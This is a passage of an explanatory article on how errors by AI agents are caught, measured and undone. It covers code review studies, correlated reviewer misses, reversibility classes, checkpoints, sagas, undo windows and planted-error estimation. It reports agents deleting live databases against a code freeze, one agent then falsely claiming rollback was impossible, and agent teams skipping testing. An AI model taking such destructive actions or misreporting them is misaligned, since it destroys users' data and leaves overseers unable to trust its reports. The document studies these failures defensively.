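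These rates don't show how many comments identified real problems, because GitHub lets people mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) treats applying a suggestion, closing the discussion and repairing the problem as three separate outcomes. The tools also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about code that didn't work properly, compared with 18% of Copilot's, many of which were about documentation or style. Developers may find it easier to accept a better code comment than new logic.

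An unresolved comment isn't necessarily false either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose. In another 67, the developer replied that the AI was wrong. Most unresolved comments got no reply, so nobody knows how many of those were right.

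Other studies report very different rates. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool. It also quotes figures from Qodo, a company that sells AI review. In Qodo's own survey, 81% of users reported better code quality, and the company says that 80% of pull requests receive no human comment when AI review is enabled. The 80% figure may mean that people had nothing to add, or that they stopped checking the code.

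Chowdhury and colleagues found that developers merged 45.2% of the 281 agent-written pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. A request that interests nobody will attract no human comments and will probably not get merged, so this gap doesn't show that AI reviews make a request less likely to succeed. The researchers also blame noise, because in 60.2% of the abandoned AI-only requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained keywords for serious problems. But they didn't run the same count on the merged requests, which may have been just as noisy. A merge rate also doesn't measure how many errors the merged code contains.

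### How many wrong changes get past an AI reviewer

Measuring that requires changes whose quality is already known. Shen and colleagues took 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of every label classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole program and run their own tests.

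| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Even at the best setting, reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong changes. At low effort, they sometimes approved a change after almost no checking. Opus found 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, and one more at high than at medium.

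If 167 of 1,000 changes were wrong, the share that the stricter tests found for Django, Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 of them and 48 of the correct ones, so roughly 65% of its rejections would be right. The review would cut the share of wrong changes in merged code from 16.7% to about 9%, for $95 in model fees plus the time people spend on the 136 rejections. That is an improvement at a low price, but about half of the errors would remain. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on 2 rejections among 35 correct changes. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and at the top of that range most rejections would be mistaken.

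The reviewers may have done better than these numbers show, because some of the supposedly wrong changes they accepted may have been acceptable. The stricter tests came from the developers' official fixes, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may check something the task never required. Another copy of Opus 5.5 made that judgment, so it needs a human check.

Another limitation is that the code was public and well known. Given only the description of a task, Opus reproduced 67% of the new lines in the official fixes, so it had probably seen many of them in training. Remembering the fix didn't seem to help. Reviews that relied on memory accepted wrong changes more often than other reviews (71% against 46%), perhaps because those changes were harder to judge. Results on a company's private code could be better or worse. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose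 agent software includes a review step of this kind.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, it is tempting to assume that two will miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. That is right only if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that the first one missed. In general, when both reviewers miss a share *m* of errors,

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

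where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two reviewers always miss the same errors. For 100 errors and *m* = 0.4:

| Correlation (ρ) | Found by the first reviewer | Added by the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 38 |

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without communicating, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 70% of those. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all errors. Both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of the total. If every error were equally hard to see, both would miss 16%.

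Another reason models may agree is that they learn from much of the same text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. The table uses similar values only as an illustration, because an error in an estimate isn't the same as a missed bug.

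In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by agents. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the agents made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. They calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

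Combining versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average fell from 387 to 131. But one very bad version produced more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly older or smaller ones, on contest problems. Majority voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

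*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by the best outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song notes that the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, which makes them harder to verify.

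A model that reviews its own work may repeat its original mistake. If an agent read "quarterly" as calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters, a second copy with the same instructions will probably read it the same way and approve the report. A different model may help, but a different kind of check may help more. Running the program in a test or checking that row counts add up doesn't depend on how any model reads the instructions.

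### When each agent leaves the checking to the others

Agents also work in teams, where one agent plans the job and others each do a part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that using more agents can mean catching fewer mistakes. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each agent or team had to choose a balance between the two.

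Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of agents working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how its teams would behave on another.

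Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice harmful results, and fix the ones they noticed. Averaged over the models, the single agents' advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs that matched on those three behaviours. These behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task.

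Having agents review each other's parts didn't consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, helped, though unevenly on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification alone didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious.

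The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The two goals conflicted, so a low safety score partly reflects a different balance between them, and the gaps don't directly measure missed errors. The drop in testing is the more general warning. If a team of agents built the online shop's refund feature, one agent or person would need the explicit job of sending the trial refund through the finished system.

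## Actions that can be undone

Some errors get past every test and reviewer and surface only after people have started using the work. Being able to undo an action can reduce the harm from these errors, though it won't reveal them.

How much an undo feature saves depends on what it can reverse. In the hypothetical office, an error that goes unnoticed for 72 hours costs $100 to repair and does $1,440 of harm. If the agent entered a wrong price in a list, a restore button might cut the repair cost to $10, which saves only $90. The office saves far more if it can also undo the consequences. It can refund customers who paid too much, but it can't recover the sales it lost when others saw the price and bought elsewhere.

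### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if no later action can do that but one can offset the effect, as a refund offsets a charge. It is irreversible if both are impossible or impractical. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses these three classes and adds a fourth for actions that change nothing.

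| Class | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Deleting the file |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancelling it and paying a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nothing will work |

Once an agent has booked the wrong ticket, better planning can't avoid the cancellation fee. Zhai and colleagues state this as a formal result, although it follows directly from the definitions. They recommend giving agents tools with a built-in way to undo each action, and delaying irreversible steps as long as possible.

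Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent or user has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of old prices meets only the first condition if the user doesn't have permission to edit the price list. If a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, restoring the list doesn't cancel the order.

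The two papers classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. The better classification depends on the mistake, since a correction works well for a wrong meeting time but does little once a salary list has gone to the wrong person.

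### A catalogue of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use, such as those for files, databases and payments, into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | 31 | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because a person has to step in | 39 | Ask every time |
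| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | Never act without authorisation |

They drafted these labels with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The draft put 31 of the sampled tools in the restorable class, but the review put only two there.

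The 51% shows how much a rater's choice of class depends on assumptions. For instance, editing a shared document may notify everyone who follows it, and a rater who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose a higher class. The figure does not measure accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be right and the reviewer was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions.

The same action can also have different results in different software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A label based only on the name "close tab" would be wrong for some users.

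A system that identifies which actions are reversible may not ask for approval less often than a simple rule that asks before every change. Waghmare and Sufi compared the two on recordings of 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simple rule would have produced 1,895 approval prompts. Their system, which also asked before some contacts with outside addresses, would have produced 1,904.

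One possible reason is that 172 of the catalogue's 203 tools that can change something are in classes that require approval, so a rule based on reversibility covers nearly the same actions as one that requires approval for every change. The irreversible class makes up 21% of the catalogue, whereas 0.8% of actual tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible. The difference is partly because a catalogue counts a rarely used tool as much as a common one.

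A third rule, which required prompts only for the most severe actions, would have cut the number of prompts to 1,087. But in separate runs where planted text had misled the agent, it would have stopped only nine of 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule and all 29 for the full system. The full system did better than the simple rule only because it treated web pages as a possible way for data to leak.

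### When a restore erases good work

Restoring an old copy of a file removes the error, but also everything people have added since. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes let a colleague edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's change. The first put back a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole file. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit.

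| After the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file for a person | Removed only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

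Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. When the snapshot erased the colleague's paragraph, the file matched the original exactly, so a test that only compared the two would have passed. A proper test also needs to check that later work has survived.

Similar problems occurred in other tools. In a database, an agent created a table and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. In Git, the agent made a commit and a contributor made another on top of it. The documented undo command goes back one commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A short check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

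These tests used small files and one change at a time, so they don't show how often such losses happen in practice. But the longer an error goes undetected, the more work can be lost in undoing it. If the hypothetical office restores its whole database to remove one week-old error, it also loses the results of about 500 later tasks, roughly 490 of them correct. It would lose much less if it recorded each task as a separate change and could reverse just one.

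### Making the real action wait

An agent can often prepare an action without carrying it out. It can leave an email as a draft for a person to send, or do a dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing anything. A checker can then examine the draft or the list while mistakes are still easy to correct.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case in which a dry run might have helped. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev got the data back, but only with help from support staff at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. He later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting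 the agent both make and execute the changes. A dry run's list of planned deletions should have included the live database, though someone would have had to read the list to notice.

A staging copy lets the agent carry out the action on a duplicate of the real system. Neon, which supplies databases to the app-building service Replit, says that when a user previews an earlier version of an app, it creates a separate branch of the database as it stood at the time of that version, without copying all the data. The preview app reads and writes only in that branch.

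Staging means running the work on a copy of the real system first. It is best at catching visible failures, such as a crash or an empty table. A silent error can be as hard to notice in the copy as in the real system, so somebody may approve it. The copy also needs its own passwords and connections, because a trial run that uses the company's real email account will send real emails.

Delayed sending holds an action for a fixed time, during which anyone can cancel it. A company might hold an agent's emails until four o'clock and have an employee look through them first. The delay helps only if someone or something checks the emails in that time, because otherwise customers get the same mistakes later.

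### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to, and returning to it is called rollback. The checkpoint can include the agent's conversation and plans, the files it is working on, or both. Restoring the conversation is simple because it is only data. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. It would not have been enough for the agent that renamed its own chat account, because the account would have kept the wrong name.

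An agent can undo a mistake and keep the work it did beforehand. For example, an agent might research hotels in steps 1 to 5, book a room for the wrong date in step 6, and plan meals in steps 7 to 12. It can cancel the room, return to the end of step 5 and keep the research. Zhai and colleagues tested this approach in 1,008 runs where the user changed the instructions partway through. The results were about as good as those from a full restart, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. The test used simulated tools that were already labelled, so the agent didn't have to work out which actions it could undo.

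People can easily misjudge what a checkpoint covers. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure. Rolling an app's code back three days can therefore leave its current data in place.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that storing an agent's state takes more resources as the agent carries more context. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory. They found more attention to storing and retrieving state than to recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

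### Chains of compensating steps

Some tasks change several systems that no single checkpoint covers. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method called a saga for such cases. The developer divides the task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

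*Accompanist* (2026) gives the example of a shop. The program reserves a product by lowering the stock count by one, then charges the customer. If the payment fails, the compensating step raises the stock count by one so someone else can buy the product.

The order of the steps affects how much it costs to undo them. Suppose an agent has to book a flight with an $80 cancellation fee and a hotel with free cancellation, and the hotel has a 10% chance of being full. If the agent books the flight first, it loses an average of $8 per trip to cancellations. If it books the hotel first, it loses nothing when the hotel is full, and it can cancel the room for free if there are no flights. Any step that can't be undone should come last. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes Atomix, a system that similarly holds back irreversible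 effects.

A compensating step needs its own permissions and can fail in its own ways. For example, the agent may be allowed to charge a card but not to refund it. If several agents work on the same data, reversing one agent's step may interfere with another's.

Using agents adds the problem of choosing the compensating steps. SagaLLM, a system that applies sagas to teams of agents, generates a compensating action for each operation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find both the right action and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. *Mnemosyne* (2026) cites a failure documented in the SagaLLM research, in which a cancelled flight left the hotel booking active. Developers can reduce this risk by writing and testing the compensating step when they create each tool.

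A saga also responds only to visible failures. If the agent reserves the wrong product and the payment goes through, no step has failed, so nothing triggers the compensation. Somebody has to notice the mistake and start it manually, perhaps after the parcel has left the warehouse.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

Rollback can create a new error if it erases the agent's record of something it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to send $500 to Bob. The bank completes the transfer, but another service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the surrounding software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it sends the money again.

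Banks and payment companies guard against duplicate payments by rejecting a second request with the same reference number. This works when a program repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and makes up a new number. The bank treats the two requests as separate payments, and Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoint restores with one model and a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten trials with one setup can't show how common the problem is, but its cause doesn't depend on the particular bank or model.

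The simplest remedy is for ordinary software to create the reference number once, store it outside the checkpoint and reuse it in every attempt. The software can also log completed external actions in a place that rollback doesn't erase. Zheng and colleagues proposed a second model that would compare each new request with such a log, but they had not yet built or tested the model.

Duplicate actions can occur even without a language model. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five software frameworks for building agents, using fixed scripts in place of a model. CrewAI repeated completed work when a run was restored, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeating actions after a pause for approval but repeated some after a crash. When several processes resumed the same paused LangGraph run at once, every process carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings. One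 approval could therefore trigger several payments. Khan supplied a fix that let only one process continue. The tests showed that these failures can happen but did not measure how often users encounter them.

### How long the undo window must last

Most ways of undoing an action expire. A company deletes old backups, a shop stops accepting returns, and a hotel's free cancellation period ends. The undo window is the time during which an action can still be reversed. It helps only if it is longer than the detection latency, which is the time between a mistake and its discovery.

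Suppose that errors take an average of *m* days to surface and that an undiscovered error has the same chance of surfacing every day, however long it has been hidden. Latencies then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of errors that surface within a window of *W* days is

share covered = 1 − e^(−W/m)

where *e* is about 2.718. If the average latency is five days, a 7-day window covers 75% of errors and a 30-day window covers 99.8%. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email covers only about one error in 700, unless something prompts people to check during those ten minutes.

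The 99.8% figure is probably too optimistic. People tend to find the easy errors first, so an error that has stayed hidden for a month is usually a hard one, less likely to surface the next day than a new error. This gives latencies a long tail. The table compares the exponential case with a mixture in which 90% of errors surface after an average of one day and the other 10% after an average of 41 days. Both have an overall average of five days.

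| Undo window | Exponential latency | Long-tailed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75.3% | 91.5% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 95.2% |
| 60 days | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

The 7-day window catches more errors in the mixture than in the exponential case because most errors in the mixture surface quickly, but extending it to 30 days helps much less. The hypothetical office makes about 520 errors a year. With a 30-day window, about one of them would surface too late in the exponential case and 25 in the mixture. For 99.8% of errors in the mixture to surface in time, the window would have to last about five months.

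The available evidence suggests that some mistakes persist for a long time. The silent failures in Wu's system lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the oldest AI-written code that Liu and colleagues examined still had about as large a share of its original problems as the newest. The true average time to discovery is also likely to be longer than any measured average, because measurements can't include errors that are still hidden.

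The undo window must also leave time to understand the error and reverse it. Wu's 60-day incident was a backup failure, and a company in that position may discover that it lost the ability to undo changes weeks ago. Regularly restoring a file from the backup is the only way to be sure that changes can still be undone.

### The Replit deletion

A short undo window is enough for errors that people notice at once, such as a missing database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change.

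The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces. But the rollback worked, and Lemkin recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. He told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

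Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. The Stack quotes him as saying that Replit had backups and offered a one-click restore of a project's entire state. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that new apps now have both kinds of database, and that developers must move changes into the live one themselves.

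Neon says it typically keeps up to seven days of history for Replit's databases. That is more than enough to undo a deletion that the owner notices the same day. If the agent had instead changed 40 of the executives' job titles, Lemkin might well not have noticed until the history was gone.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about an outage in December 2025. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

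Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false, although The Decoder reports that multiple Amazon employees had confirmed one to the *Financial Times*.

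Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, and it never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't determine what happened. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can only delete a live system if somebody has given it access. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before any action. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

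The service returned, and Amazon's statement mentions no lost data, but restoring the service could not undo the hours customers had gone without it. Recreating an environment may restore it perfectly and still take most of a day, so a company should test both whether its recovery procedure works and how long it takes.

### Objections to relying on undo

Restricting agents to reversible actions can stop them from doing their job. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that refused any change unless it could find an acceptable way to reverse it. Six models were run on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The restriction raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

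The benefits were greatest for weaker models in the airline tasks, where one model's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47. In the shop tasks, the score of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so an agent with a lower score could still make fewer serious mistakes. But a company would have to value that safety highly to accept an agent that completes half as many tasks.

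Some tasks are also irreversible because the user wants the result to be final, such as paying a supplier or submitting a job application. The agent can still do all the preparation reversibly and ask for approval just before the last step. If there are many similar actions, it can start with a few. A company with a newsletter for 5,000 customers could send it to 50 of them first and wait a day. If one of them reports a broken link, the company can fix it before sending the newsletter to the other 4,950.

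People may also check less carefully when they believe they can undo anything. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. They showed 37 people recorded runs in this interface and in an ordinary chat window, with the same outcomes in both. People trusted the agent more with the new interface and felt more able to recover from mistakes. That trust may be justified, since the interface also offered independent checks and ways to recover. The comparison measured what people felt, so it doesn't show whether they missed more errors with the new interface.

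Checking less can be sensible if undo actually reduces the harm. In the hypothetical office, a check by a reviewer who finds 39% of errors was worth about 11 minutes of the reviewer's time when an error did $1,440 of harm. If undo lowers the harm to $200, the same check is worth about a minute and a half. But less checking also means that errors stay hidden longer. If the average latency rises from five days to ten, the share of errors that surface within a 7-day undo window falls from 75% to 50%, even under the optimistic exponential assumption. Many errors that the office could have undone would then surface too late.

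## Estimating how many errors a checking process misses

To decide how long an undo window should last, or how much checking is worthwhile, a team needs to know how many errors its agents make, including the ones nobody has found. A count of reported errors can't provide this number, because it depends on two unknowns:

errors found = errors made × share caught

The reviewers in the hypothetical office report four errors a week. They could be catching 40% of ten errors and missing six, or catching 80% of five and missing one.

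A low count of reported errors can even mean that nobody checked. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial figures that another AI had drafted. Its instructions said to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures in a draft would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave that rate as 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four runs. That was reasonable given the instructions, but a manager who saw only the number of reported errors could have concluded that the drafts were excellent.

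The count also depends on what the checkers consider an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI systems that write up medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged problem rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

To tell good work from poor checking, a team needs to measure separately what share of errors its checkers catch. The most direct way is to give the checkers work that contains a known number of errors.

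### Planted errors

A planted error is a known error that someone puts into work on purpose, without telling the checkers where it is. Suppose a batch of work contains 20 planted errors, and the checkers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. They caught 60% of the planted errors. If they also caught 60% of the real ones, then

real errors = real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

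and 20 real errors are still hidden. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between about 37 and 83.

Estimating missed errors from the share of planted errors that checkers catch assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method in software testing to a 1972 proposal by Mills, and cites an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted errors are much easier to find. If checkers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones, the estimate is 50 real errors, with 20 still hidden. But if they catch only 40% of the real errors, there are actually 75, with 45 still hidden.

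How many errors a checker misses also depends on the kind of error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A team that plants only wrong numbers will therefore learn little about how often its checkers overlook a missing refund or a skipped venue.

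*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a more careful design. Each altered copy of a paper contained only about four errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, and the reviewers also received a clean copy so the researchers could count false alarms. A team can make planted errors more realistic by reusing old mistakes. In some of the documents that Briand and colleagues studied, the experimenters had put back errors made by the original writers. But someone had to find each of those errors first, so a collection of old mistakes leaves out the ones that are hardest to find.

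### False threats in airport baggage

Airports plant errors on a large scale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that inserts recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' baggage. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they find too few of these false threats.

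Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the false threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 images judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more false threats also do better on a separate detection test.

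Planted targets can also make people better at finding rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. In one experiment, a quarter of the trials contained a planted target, usually the same one of the two letters. In the ordinary trials, people found that letter 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% without planting. People improved even without being told afterwards where the planted target had been, although this feedback seemed to help with the letter that was planted less often.

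Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted trials, but they did not appear to search more thoroughly. When every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Reviewers who see many planted arithmetic errors may likewise get better at spotting only arithmetic errors. Real baggage is more varied than letters on a screen, but the paper cites research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not.

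Planting errors therefore changes the catch rate it is supposed to measure. A team that plants them for one month and then stops can't assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share.

### What can go wrong with planting

A planted error can stay in the work and reach a customer. Whoever plants the errors should keep a list of them, with the original text, where the reviewers can't see it. The software should block release until someone has restored the original text for every item on the list. Nobody should plant errors in live payments or anything else that takes effect at once. An agent that reads a planted error may build on it or save it to long-term memory, so it is safer to plant the error in a separate copy after the agent has finished and discard the copy once the review ends.

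Planting errors can also damage reviewers' trust in their team. People may resent a secret test, and a reviewer who suspects that every strange result is planted may be slow to report a real emergency. Managers can reduce both problems by announcing that they plant errors, though not where, and by revealing each one as soon as the review is over. If they use the scores to punish people, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted errors look like instead of looking for real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry similarly about screeners who search for signs of an artificial image instead of for weapons.

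### Two independent checkers

Two checkers who work separately can provide an estimate of missed errors without the need to plant any. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that a piece of work contains *N* errors. Checker A finds *a* of them, checker B finds *b*, and *m* errors are on both lists. B found *m* of A's *a* errors, so B's catch rate on those errors is *m*/*a*. If B catches the same share of all the errors, then b/N = m/a, and so

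N = a × b ÷ m

If A finds 24 errors, B finds 20 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40. Together they found 32 different errors, so about eight are still undetected.

The estimate is too low when some errors are harder to see than others. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, two reviewers each missed 40% of all errors, and both missed 25%. Out of 100 errors, each would find 60, and 45 would be on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 45 = 80 errors. The reviewers have found 75 between them, so they would think five remain when there are actually 25.

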